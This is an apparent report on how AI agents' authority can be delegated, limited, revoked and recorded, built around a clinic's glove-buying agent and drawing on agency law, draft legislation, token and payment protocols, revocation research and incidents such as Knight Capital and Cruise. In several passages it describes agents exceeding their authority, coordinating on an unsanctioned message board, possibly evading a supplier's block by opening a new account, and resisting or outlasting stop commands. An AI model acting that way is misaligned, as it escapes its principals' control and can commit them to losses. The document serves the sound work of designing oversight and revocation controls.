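The alternative is to define the forbidden result and watch for it. Some systems label sensitive data and carry the label through every later step, so that a summary of the appointment list has the same label as the list. The system then blocks any email with that label to a supplier, whichever tools the agent used to write it. But the clinic also uses the appointment list to estimate how many gloves it needs, so the label would also block the glove order if the system applied it strictly. Before the agent starts, someone has to decide that a total such as "12,000 gloves" may leave the clinic but names may not.

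Checks on each agent are even weaker when agents share what they find. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts METR's finding that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board around the time of the Hugging Face break-in, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. A history of only one agent would miss a plan that another had helped to make.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorising AI agents and named two main unresolved gaps: limits on accumulated actions and the enforcement of limits while an agent runs.

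### Authenticated delegation

So far, the clinic has enforced its limits by itself. A supplier or website can help only if it has information about those limits, and it usually receives only a valid login.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to tell it. They extend OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, by using three tokens:

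1. An identity provider issues a token that identifies the user, as it does today.
2. A second token identifies the AI agent, and may describe what it can do and its known limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token that says what this agent may do on the user's behalf. It should also say when the permission expires or where to check whether the user has withdrawn it.
4. The website checks that the delegation token refers to a valid user and a valid agent, and then grants access within the stated scope.

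The signature prevents anyone else from forging or widening the grant. With a signed grant, Amazon would have known that it was dealing with Perplexity's Assistant and which customer the Assistant was acting for, but it could still have refused the Assistant access.

A limit that the other side can read might also help the clinic escape the one-year contract. If the agent's token had included the limit "no commitments beyond this quarter", the supplier could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent was authorised to sign for a year. The clinic could also try to invoke the UN Model Law's exception for unexpected actions. Suppliers might respond by not reading tokens, and courts would then have to decide whether they should have read them.

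The common standards do not yet carry this much information. OAuth 2.0 lets one program access a person's account in another. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that it assumes a human is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from the person to a single program. An AI agent working overnight through three sub-agents breaks both assumptions. Without changes to the standard, developers tend either to let the agent pose as the user or to give it a permanent key with broad access. As of April 2026, no widely used token format recorded a chain of delegations that a website could verify.

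*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require systems to validate the entire delegation chain and check that nobody passes on more authority than they hold. It also recommends time limits and lets organisations cap the chain's length. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued. They would instead check conditions at every request, such as whether the agent is still working inside the company's network.

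A valid credential can still omit part of what the user meant. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential containing only "may send mail". The mail server finds the credential valid and would also send the summary to Bob. Every component has worked correctly, but the limits on recipient and content never reached the mail server.

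Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a subset rule, like attenuation. Everything the credentials and checks allow must lie within what the user approved. Requests that ought to fail are a useful test of whether a new system follows this rule, because if an agent happens to write only to Alice, nobody will notice that it could also write to others.

### Signed payment mandates

Payments are a natural place to enforce limits because nearly every purchase has to pass through a bank or card network. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates". A user who is present at the time of purchase signs the exact basket and price. Otherwise, the user can sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent may buy when an offer meets them.

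In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate design from their company, ChainIT. An organisation first records what the agent may pay for, whom it may pay, how much it may spend per transaction and in total, when its authority starts and ends, and whether it may pass that authority on. The agent can then propose a payment but never holds the keys to the account.

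For each proposal, the system computes a digest, a short code derived from details such as the payee and the amount. Any material change produces a different digest, so an agent can't get approval for one payment and make another. The system reserves the money and issues a credential that works only once and only for that payment. A proposal outside the recorded grant, such as one to a new payee, goes to a person, who approves that exact digest.

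In the paper, a company describes its own product and reports no trials, but the design would deal with several of the clinic's problems. The three sub-agents couldn't spend $60,000 between them, because they would share one spending limit, and two simultaneous orders couldn't draw on the same money.

A payment mandate would probably not stop the one-year contract, because the details the paper lists for the digest describe a payment, and the agent creates the obligation earlier, when it accepts the supplier's terms. The mandate can block payment of the later invoices, but the clinic would still owe the money. To control commitments, the clinic has to restrict what the agent may sign as well as what it may pay.

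### What limits cannot express

Limits work well for things a computer can count or look up, such as dollars, dates and names on a list. They can't express "a reasonable price" or "gloves the nurses will like", because someone has to judge whether a purchase meets such a standard. A manager can replace a standard with a number, for instance by banning gloves above 12 cents each, but then the agent can't buy any if a shortage pushes the price to 13 cents.

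Limits also apply regardless of why an agent is doing something. An agent might look up a supplier's address to send a complaint or a threat, and a limit on lookups would treat both cases the same way. Limits therefore cap the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its choices sensible. For example, a spending limit might not have stopped Mona from buying 3,000 rubber gloves, because the purchase could have been well within a café's budget.

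Some critics worry that strict limits make agents useless. CaMeL imposes such limits by fixing the agent's plan before it reads any outside data and then checking each use of a tool against a policy. In 2025, its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an agent with no such defence.

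A loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for a clinic with patient records. But AgentDojo tests whether outsiders can hijack an agent with planted text. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped their authority more often under ordinary pressures than under attack, so a result about hijacking doesn't show how well limits contain the sub-goals an agent sets for itself.

An agent can also choose plans that need less authority. Zhou and Zhang write the condition as *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, where *A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires and *G* is the set the user has already granted. If one supplier accepts orders without an account and another requires a portal login, an agent that lacks the login should try the first supplier. Many systems instead pick a plan and then work out the smallest set of permissions for it, so they treat the login as necessary even when another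 plan would not need it.

### Trading algorithms and Knight Capital

Stock market regulation is the oldest well-developed legal model for limits of this kind. Brokers have long let software decide when to trade and how to split a large order into smaller ones, and regulators don't try to approve each decision.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must block orders that would put a customer or the broker over a preset limit on total credit or capital. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size is out of range. In general, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer's algorithm can't relax them. The broker reviews the checks every year, and its chief executive certifies them.

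Knight Capital, one of the largest US brokers, showed on August 1, 2012 what can happen without such controls. The SEC's later order sets out the sequence:

1. Knight had a program that took in "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent.
2. Its technicians installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth.
3. The new code reused a signal that had once activated an old function, which Knight no longer used but had never deleted.
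4. When the market opened, the signal activated the old function on the eighth server.
5. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that told this function when a parent order was complete. The server therefore kept sending child orders.

In about 45 minutes, the program made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those malfunction too.

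Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not linked it to any automatic control on the firm's total exposure, so the limit did not stop any trading. In the terms used for the clinic, the child orders were no longer connected to the parent's balance.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under Rule 15c3-5. The case strongly supports automatic limits, but it is weaker evidence that a rule is enough to produce them, because the rule already applied to Knight when the loss occurred.

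The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 is more detailed and requires firms that trade by algorithm to set price ranges, a maximum value and volume for each order, and a maximum number of messages to an exchange. They must also count how many times a strategy has run. After a preset number of repetitions, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This control would have been very useful at Knight Capital. A firm may override a blocked order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. Firms also need a "kill function" that immediately cancels all their outstanding orders, and they must assess their systems and controls every year.

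The clinic could copy much of this, for example by capping the value of each order and making the agent stop after five orders in a day. The controls should run in the purchasing system or at the bank, where the agent can't edit them.

Limits are easier to enforce on trading systems than on the clinic's agent, however, because every order to an exchange has the same few fields, such as price and quantity, and passes through a small number of gateways. The clinic's agent can commit the clinic to a contract by email, which has no field for the total value. To make its limits equally dependable, the clinic would have to prevent the agent from accepting terms by email and make it place every order through one form.

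### The AI AGENT Act

No general US statute requires such limits for consumers' AI agents, but a bill before the Senate would move toward requiring them. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. His office had released a discussion draft on June 29.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft bill from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), would give users of large online platforms a right to appoint an AI agent, which it calls a "custodial user agent". The agent must have the user's express authorisation to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner", and would get no more access to a platform than its user has. Platforms count as large if they have more than 50 million US customers, so the right would cover Amazon but probably not a wholesaler of medical gloves.

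Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the introduced bill describes the same right of delegation. Providers of these agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop standards for verifiable, limited delegation. These provisions could give proposals like South and colleagues' a legal basis.

The June draft's rule on sub-delegation bars an agent from transferring any authority it received from the user to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" without the user's express, specific and revocable authorisation. Whoever receives the authority takes on the same duties. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office summarises the clause more broadly, as a ban on any delegation or transfer without such consent.

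The two versions could lead to different results for an agent with three sub-agents. If "operated by another entity" applies to everything before it, a provider could divide a task among its own sub-agents without asking the user. On the broader reading, the user would have to agree to each sub-agent, which would be tedious if a shopping agent routinely started a dozen.

Neither version deals with shared budgets. A user could consent to three sub-agents that together spend $60,000 when the allowance was $40,000. The user would then have to rely on a more general duty in the draft, which forbids an agent from acting inconsistently with the user's "directions or reasonable expectations". Overspending by half should easily breach that duty.

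The draft bars anyone from waiving, limiting or modifying the agent's duties by contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". The introduced bill also makes the duties non-waivable, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. This is stricter than ordinary agency law, which lets a principal who knows the facts consent to specific conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The stricter rule makes sense for consumers, who click through terms they haven't read. It may be less suitable for a company that has negotiated its own terms, although *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) presents the bill as giving choices to businesses as well as individuals.

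Davis Wright Tremaine note that the bill doesn't specify when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an agent acts without authorisation. In their example, a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and it books one far more expensive than the user expected. A price cap would prevent the worst outcomes there, but the agent would still have to interpret "good". The bill leaves the issue of losses for later, though it directs several agencies to develop proposals on harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

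The bill is also written for agents that enter platforms through a separate interface, and doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser. Perplexity's Assistant, the product at issue in the leading court case, works through the user's browser, so it could fall outside the leading bill.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) discusses the June draft and doubts that the technology is ready. She argues that developers can't yet produce reliable records of why an agent did something. A user's interests are also hard to specify, because shoppers care about price, quality, ethics and status, and an agent's honest mistake may be hard to tell from favouritism. She also worries that the FTC has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners.

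Her technical objections apply more to the duty of loyalty than to the requirement of limited scope. A court would need to know a good deal about an agent's reasons to decide whether the agent had favoured its provider over its user, but it could tell from the receipts alone whether the agent had exceeded a $40,000 spending limit.

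## Withdrawing authority while the system is working

Revocation is the withdrawal of authority before the task is complete or the term has run out. The clinic's agent has a $40,000 spending limit, but the manager may want it to stop long before it reaches that limit. Suppose the manager looks at the order history at 2:00 one afternoon, finds that the agent is buying $400 worth of gloves every two minutes, and revokes its authority to buy anything more.

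### Revocation in private law

A principal can nearly always revoke a legal agent's authority. Under section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), revocation ends the agent's actual authority, whatever they had agreed. If the clinic had promised its purchasing manager all the buying until December, it could still withdraw that authority in October. Williston likewise writes in *The Law Of Contracts* that a revocation ends the agency even if it breaks a contract. The purchasing manager might then sue for damages, but could no longer buy in the clinic's name.

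The main exception, in sections 3.12 and 3.13, is a "power given as security". If the clinic borrows $50,000 and gives the lender the power to collect repayments from the clinic's bank account, the clinic normally can't cancel that power until it repays the loan, because the power exists to protect the lender. If the lender used software to collect the money, the clinic would have no right to switch the software off.

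Under Section 3.09, authority also ends, without any message, once the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A human buyer who hears that the clinic has burned down should stop ordering gloves, but software may never receive that information.

Revocation doesn't undo agreements the agent has already made, so if it agreed at 1:58 to buy gloves, the clinic still has to pay for them. A revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, so a human buyer who orders at 2:01, before the manager's message arrives, still has authority.

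Suppliers need notice too, because under section 3.11 apparent authority can outlast actual authority. It ends only when the outsider dealing with the agent can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. A supplier that has filled the clinic's orders for weeks and has not been told of the withdrawal could hold the clinic to the next order.

If the law treats an AI agent as a tool, notice to the supplier matters even more. The clinic can't escape the 2:10 order by proving that it told its software to stop at 2:00, because the software's order counts as the clinic's own. It has a much better argument if it emailed the supplier at 2:05 to say that it would no longer honor automated orders. The supplier's ordering system might still accept the 2:10 order before anyone read the email, and a court would then have to decide whether the supplier should have known about the notice.

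### Decisions a public body has already announced

Public officials can usually withdraw a delegation as well. In Australian federal law, for example, a power to make a written instrument generally includes the power to revoke it. The director of the public hospital could therefore stop the fee-waiver agent, but might not be able to take back the waivers it has already sent out, even if a statute had authorised the agent to grant them.

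In the English case *Re 56 Denton Road, Twickenham* (1952), the War Damage Commission, which compensated the owners of bombed buildings, told an owner how it had classified the damage to a house, then tried to change the classification. The court held that a decision affecting someone's rights is final once the public body has communicated it, unless the body called it provisional, a statute allows changes or the person consents.

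Courts have been more willing to allow withdrawal where a benefit is discretionary. In *Rootkin v Kent County Council* (1981), a council had agreed to pay for a girl's journey to school because it thought she lived more than three miles away. It measured again, found that she lived closer, and stopped paying. The Court of Appeal allowed this. German law lets an authority withdraw an unlawful decision but often protects people who have relied on it, for instance by spending the money.

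So the director can hold back any letters still in the queue, but a patient who already has a letter waiving $4,000 may be able to keep the waiver. A legislature can change this result, as Australia's did when it let the head of the NDIS replace a computer program's decisions.

### Stopping software that has handed work on

A clinic that revokes a human buyer's authority only has to tell that person. If the buyer is an AI agent, it may have started three sub-agents with their own logins, queued some orders for the night and scheduled a weekly stock check that triggers more orders. It may also have saved a plan that a restarted copy would resume. All of these can remain in place after the manager closes the program.

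Zhou and Zhang explain that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an action has progressed. The clinic can discard a draft order, but once the agent has submitted it, revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel the order, and the clinic needs the supplier's help. If the agent has sent a patient's name to a supplier, revocation can't undo the disclosure.

A stop command may fail to stop even an action that is still on the clinic's own computers. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks, the programs that run an AI agent and its tools. The tests used small scripted tasks with no AI model, so any failure came from the framework. Khan found that each framework had a way of running a tool that let the action take effect after the framework had reported it cancelled. Some frameworks stopped a tool cleanly in one mode but not when it ran in the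 background, a difference that the clinic's manager would never see.

Pausing an agent can fail too. Five of the six frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, another action that started in the same step went ahead during the pause. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows on one framework. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause took effect, but none of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did. This may rarely matter in everyday use, because models doing realistic customer-service tasks tended to make changes one at a time.

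Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that checks every action and rejects any from a cancelled run. It blocked all the failures he had measured and added about a millisecond per action. Like a stockbroker's kill function, it works only if no action can bypass it.

### Ending a grant everywhere

A gate at the clinic can't stop an order that is already waiting in another company's queue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to withdraw authority from work spread over several companies' systems. It calls the original grant a root and defines the root's authority as stopped when no listed system will accept a new action under it and the parties have accounted for every action already accepted. This definition allows other work to continue and doesn't require anyone to finish the task or undo past orders.

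For the clinic, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The clinic records in a permanent ledger that the grant has ended. From then on, nobody can issue credentials or start sub-agents under it.
2. It finds everything that depends on the grant, such as sub-agents, logins, queued orders and scheduled jobs. This works only if each item carries a record of the grant it is using and of where it came from.
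3. Each supplier, bank or other system where an action could take effect installs a "fence", a check that rejects anything under the old grant.
4. The systems reconcile whatever they had passed to one another. Every handover has a unique number, and each number must have exactly one outcome: accepted, rejected or expired.
5. Each system signs a report of what it has closed and what it accepted before its fence went up.
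6. A verifier combines the reports and returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

The verifier returns "not quiescent" if an order is known to be live and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. Waiting longer doesn't turn either result into a success.

Suppose the clinic ends the grant at 2:00 and a supplier installs its fence at 2:05. An order the supplier accepts at 2:03 stands, and the supplier must issue a receipt for it. The supplier rejects the same order if it arrives at 2:06. This fits agency law quite well, because a supplier that hasn't heard of the revocation could often enforce the 2:03 order anyway.

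Finding the descendants of a revoked grant takes more than following the chain of sub-agents and deleting them all, because some may also have authority under another grant. For example, the vendor runs one rush-order agent for two clinics. If the first clinic revokes its grant, the agent should keep working for the second. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, a price search that both clinics had authorised could also continue, but only if the second clinic's grant is enough by itself and the system authorises the search again under that grant rather than just relabelling it. If the search needed both clinics' permission, it has to end.

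Zhu and Wang prove that, under their assumptions, the verifier never returns "quiescent" while a listed system could still accept a new action under the old grant. They also prove that if a system neither lists its pending work nor installs a fence, an outsider can't tell whether it still holds a live order, so "indeterminate" is the only sound answer.

They then ran 17 scripted cases, and all came out as predicted. An action the program had already scheduled still went through when they only cancelled the task, and also when they ended the grant without a fence. Adding the fence blocked it. A separate checking program rejected all 44 records they had deliberately falsified. The tests ran on a local program with dummy actions, so they support the logic of the protocol but give no evidence that a bank or other business would adopt it.

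The proof assumes a complete list of the systems where the grant could take effect, which seems especially doubtful for an agent that sets its own sub-goals. In the fifth week, the clinic's agent opened an unplanned trade account with a supplier. If that supplier isn't on the list, it never installs a fence, and the verifier could return "quiescent" while the supplier still accepts orders. The clinic would have to stop the agent from opening accounts, or make it register each account before using it.

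Once the agent has stopped, the clinic should avoid deleting it. Surapani and colleagues recommend separate "suspended" and "retired" states, so that withdrawing an agent's authority doesn't also destroy the evidence of what it did.

### How long a credential outlives its revocation

Until suppliers install fences, the clinic has to rely on the agent's credentials. It can let a credential expire, recall it, or have someone check it before every order.

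If the agent spends *c* dollars every *d* minutes and its credential has *L* minutes left, it can spend up to

*c* × *L*/*d*

after the clinic revokes its authority. With $400 orders every two minutes, that comes to $12,000 for a credential with an hour left and $1,200 for one with six minutes left. These are worst cases, in which the manager revokes just after the agent has renewed its credential. A revocation at a random moment would cost half as much on average.

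*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) derives similar limits for the other methods and adds a credential that expires after a fixed number of actions.

| Method | Most the clinic's agent could spend after 2:00 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after an hour | $12,000 | Slow to take effect |
| Expiry after six minutes | $1,200 | Ten renewals an hour |
| Recall that reaches suppliers within a minute | $400 | Fails at any supplier that is offline |
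| Live check before every order | $400, if an order has just passed the check | No orders while the checking service is down |
| Expiry after three orders | $1,200 | A renewal every three orders |

A credential that expires after a set number of orders has an advantage if the agent speeds up. At one order every ten seconds, a six-minute credential would let the agent spend $14,400, while a three-order credential would still stop it at $1,200.

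Parakhin also ran a simulation with agents that took 100 actions per unit of time. After revocation, they took 6,000 unauthorised actions when credentials lasted 60 units, 500 when a recall took five units to arrive, and 50 when each credential covered 50 actions. These figures follow from the formulas, so the simulation is a check on the arithmetic. Results in practice may differ because real networks lose messages and real services cache old answers.

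Sub-agents need credentials that lapse along with their parent's. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which the parent must regularly prove that it is still active. If the clinic revokes the parent's authority, the proofs stop and the sub-agents' credentials lapse within a known time.

Short-lived credentials slow a system down and make it less reliable. A one-hour credential needs eight renewals in an eight-hour day, and a six-minute credential needs 80. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that refreshing credentials and checking them online both slow transactions, but considers the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases. Outages may matter more to the clinic. If the renewal service fails for ten minutes, an agent with a six-minute credential will have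 to stop, while an agent with a one-hour credential has a one-in-six chance of needing to renew during the outage.

The clinic can give each credential a different lifetime. One that only reads stock counts could last all day, while the one that places orders could last six minutes.

### When stopping is worse than finishing

Suppose the agent has just cancelled the clinic's standing order for gloves and is about to order from another supplier. If the manager stops it now, the clinic has nine days of gloves left and none on the way.

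The agent should stop when told to, even if one could argue that the manager would want it to finish. If it may carry on whenever it judges stopping to be worse, it can veto its own revocation, and its judgement may be the reason the manager wants it to stop. A human agent has no such veto, because section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's text requires a legal agent to follow the principal's lawful instructions, including an instruction to stop. A human buyer would, however, mention the cancelled order before leaving, and software should be able to do the same.

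Zhu and Wang treat ending a grant of authority and undoing its effects as separate tasks, and undoing the effects needs its own authority. The manager could therefore end the agent's purchasing authority and give it a new permission to place one replacement order of up to $3,000 by 5 p.m. If the manager no longer trusts the agent at all, a nurse can place the order. Better still, the clinic could require from the start that the agent secure a replacement before it cancels anything.

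A system is hardest to stop safely while it is moving. A self-driving car can't switch itself off on a motorway, so engineers give it a routine for ending a trip safely, such as pulling over. On October 2, 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco after another driver had knocked her into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). Pulling over is usually sensible, but here it would have been much better for the car to stay where it was.

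### When a regulator or a platform withdraws permission

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV, which regulates self-driving cars in the state, immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*). The department had found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that the company had not disclosed the full details of a collision. The suspension had no fixed length, but the department told Cruise what it had to do to get the permits back.

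Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so it could still operate in San Francisco, as Axios reported in *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). Within days, the company went further than the state had required and grounded its entire driverless fleet. Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, describe this as an attempt to regain public trust.

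California had permitted Cruise to run driverless cars but had never used them to act on its behalf, so it wasn't Cruise's principal. Suspending that permission made driverless trips unlawful, but Cruise had to stop the cars itself. If a regulator withdraws permission from a company that can't reach its own systems, the systems may keep operating.

A platform can also shut out an agent whose user still wants it to work, as Amazon tried to do with Perplexity's Assistant. *Delegation Rights* uses an economic model to examine who should have this power. If platforms can withdraw access at will, users and developers have less reason to invest in agents that depend on those platforms. But if only users can withdraw it, some of the harm from unsafe agents falls on the platform and on other people. The paper favours certification, under which a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely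 for being automated but could exclude one that ignored its user's revocation. The simulations behind this proposal are only illustrative.

A system that sets its own sub-goals may work around an outsider's withdrawal of authority. If a supplier closes the clinic's account, the agent still has its goal and its budget, and it may treat the closure like any other failed step. It might then open a second account under a slightly different name. The clinic should therefore require the agent to stop and report to the manager when it is refused access, at least when the refusal comes from a person or a policy rather than a crashed website.

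### June 2026: the model goes and the authority stays

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

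The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute, and it first failed at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the cut-off order (Willison, 2026). The clinic's agent could have spent its entire $40,000 budget in that time by making one $400 purchase every two minutes.

The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic objected that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and argued that such powers should rest on a transparent statutory process. California had treated Cruise better in that respect, because it cited the regulations it applied and explained how the company could regain permission to operate.

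No user had revoked anything. If the clinic's agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have lost only the model that chose its sub-goals. The manager's instruction, the supplier logins and the payment card would all have remained valid.

Another model could easily have replaced Fable 5. The error message Willison received directed callers to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and the newsletter Claude Marketplaces reported that new sessions switched to that model or to the user's default. An agent set up to switch automatically could have used Fable 5's saved plan to keep buying gloves that evening.

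Whether the clinic had authorised this depends on what it thought it was delegating to. Under section 3.07, a human agent's authority ends when the agent dies, and a colleague can't inherit it. By analogy, Opus 4.8 would need a new grant. But if the model is a tool, the law requires no new permission to replace it, just as it requires none to replace a broken printer.

The tool view is probably right legally, since the clinic would be bound by the orders either way. But it is a poor guide for the manager, because models with the same written permissions can behave quite differently, as Andon Labs found when it let three of them run businesses. The manager might reasonably let a substitute model finish an order already under way but not start new ones.

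Substitution can also happen without an emergency. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it added a stricter safety filter, which sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. If the clinic's agent runs unattended, a different model may choose the next step before anyone sees the notice.

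## What the records must show

After stopping the agent, the clinic's manager may find the one-year glove contract and want to know how it came about. The owners will ask too, and later perhaps a judge. The software can't give evidence, and any explanation it generates afterwards may be wrong, so the clinic depends on records made at the time of the contract.

### Who needs the records

A judge hearing the clinic's claim against its vendor would need to know what the agent was allowed to do when it accepted the contract. If the manager has edited the instructions since then, the current version won't show this. The judge would also want some assurance that the log is genuine. In US federal courts, a certificate from a qualified person can be enough to authenticate a computer-generated record, but the other side can still dispute its contents.

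If a hospital's agent refuses a patient a fee waiver, she needs to know which facts counted against her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different.

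An auditor usually wants to test a claim about many actions, such as "the manager approves every commitment above $5,000". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. One proven exception contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each action complied. With neither, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should say which record is missing.

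The principal has the simplest need. Under section 8.12 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a human buyer must keep accounts of the money they spend for the clinic, and the manager will want the same from software. But accounts would show the first $12,000 monthly invoice as an ordinary purchase, so the manager also needs to see that the agent's aim has changed, preferably before the supplier has a signed contract.

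Together, these readers need to know who gave the authority, what it covered at the time, which sub-goal the agent adopted or dropped and why, what the agent then did, which credential it used, and who approved the act.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct logging duty, but it covers only high-risk systems and, for the listed uses, applies only from December 2027. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the organisation using the system need for monitoring.

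For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 12 also lists the minimum that records must contain, including the start and end of each use, the database searched and the people who verified a match. It has no such list for other systems, and aai-institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, says the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

A lawyer could argue that Article 12 covers changed sub-goals anyway. The article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and it is hard to trace what an agent did with a patient's application without knowing which sub-goal it was pursuing. This is a sensible reading, but a provider could answer that a list of the agent's actions is enough, and the text doesn't settle the point.

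Article 19 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

The clinic's glove-buying agent isn't high-risk, so neither article applies to it. A clinic that copied the six-month minimum anyway could delete its records too soon. If the agent signed the contract on November 3, 2026, the clinic would delete the log on May 3, 2027, with half the contract still to run. English law generally gives a party six years to sue for breach of contract, and US sales law usually gives four.

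Public bodies have a separate duty to give reasons. Under section 13 of Australia's Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act, a person who can challenge a decision can generally demand a written statement of the findings on material facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires authorities to include the main factual and legal reasons in a written decision, but it excuses them where they use automatic equipment and the circumstances don't call for reasons.

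A statement of reasons needn't explain how the investigation changed direction. Suppose the hospital's agent starts by checking whether a patient has lost her home, then switches to looking for undeclared income and finds some on a bank statement. The hospital could give the income as its reason and cite the bank statement without explaining why the agent looked for it.

### Australia's transparency duty

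From December 10, 2026, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper from the country's privacy regulator, sets out three conditions:

1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
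2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must then describe the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone and the kinds in which they play a substantial part. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that the duty can still apply when a manager signs off the result. The regulator, the OAIC, released guidance on September 30 with *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

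This duty is fairly light, because the organisation doesn't have to notify the people affected, and they get no new right to contest a decision or ask for information about it. Since July 2026, Western Australia has required its own public bodies to notify people, give them information on request and provide a way to ask for human intervention.

Even so, a clinic whose agent sets sub-goals could find the federal duty difficult to meet. The duty covers "refusing or failing to make a decision". If a Brisbane clinic's agent stops booking appointments for patients in debt, as in the Dublin example, the clinic may have a new kind of decision to disclose, but it can't do so unless it knows about the decision. The clinic might say that it never "arranged for" the program to make this decision, since it only supplied a goal. The regulator seems to read the phrase more broadly, because its examples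 include an employer that merely permits staff to use a chatbot for assessments that determine promotions.

None of these laws expressly requires a record of the sub-goals that a system adopts, changes or drops. In the United States, the AI AGENT Act would require consumers' agents to act in a documented way, but it is still a bill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log how an agent breaks its goal into parts, which plans it rejects and how retrieved information influences its decisions.

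Technical standards may eventually add detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft by June, while a related European standard was at an earlier stage.

### The entry for November 3

On November 3, in the fifth week of the quarter, the clinic's agent drops the sub-goal "buy this month's stock" and adopts "sign a one-year contract". A useful entry might contain the following:

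| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
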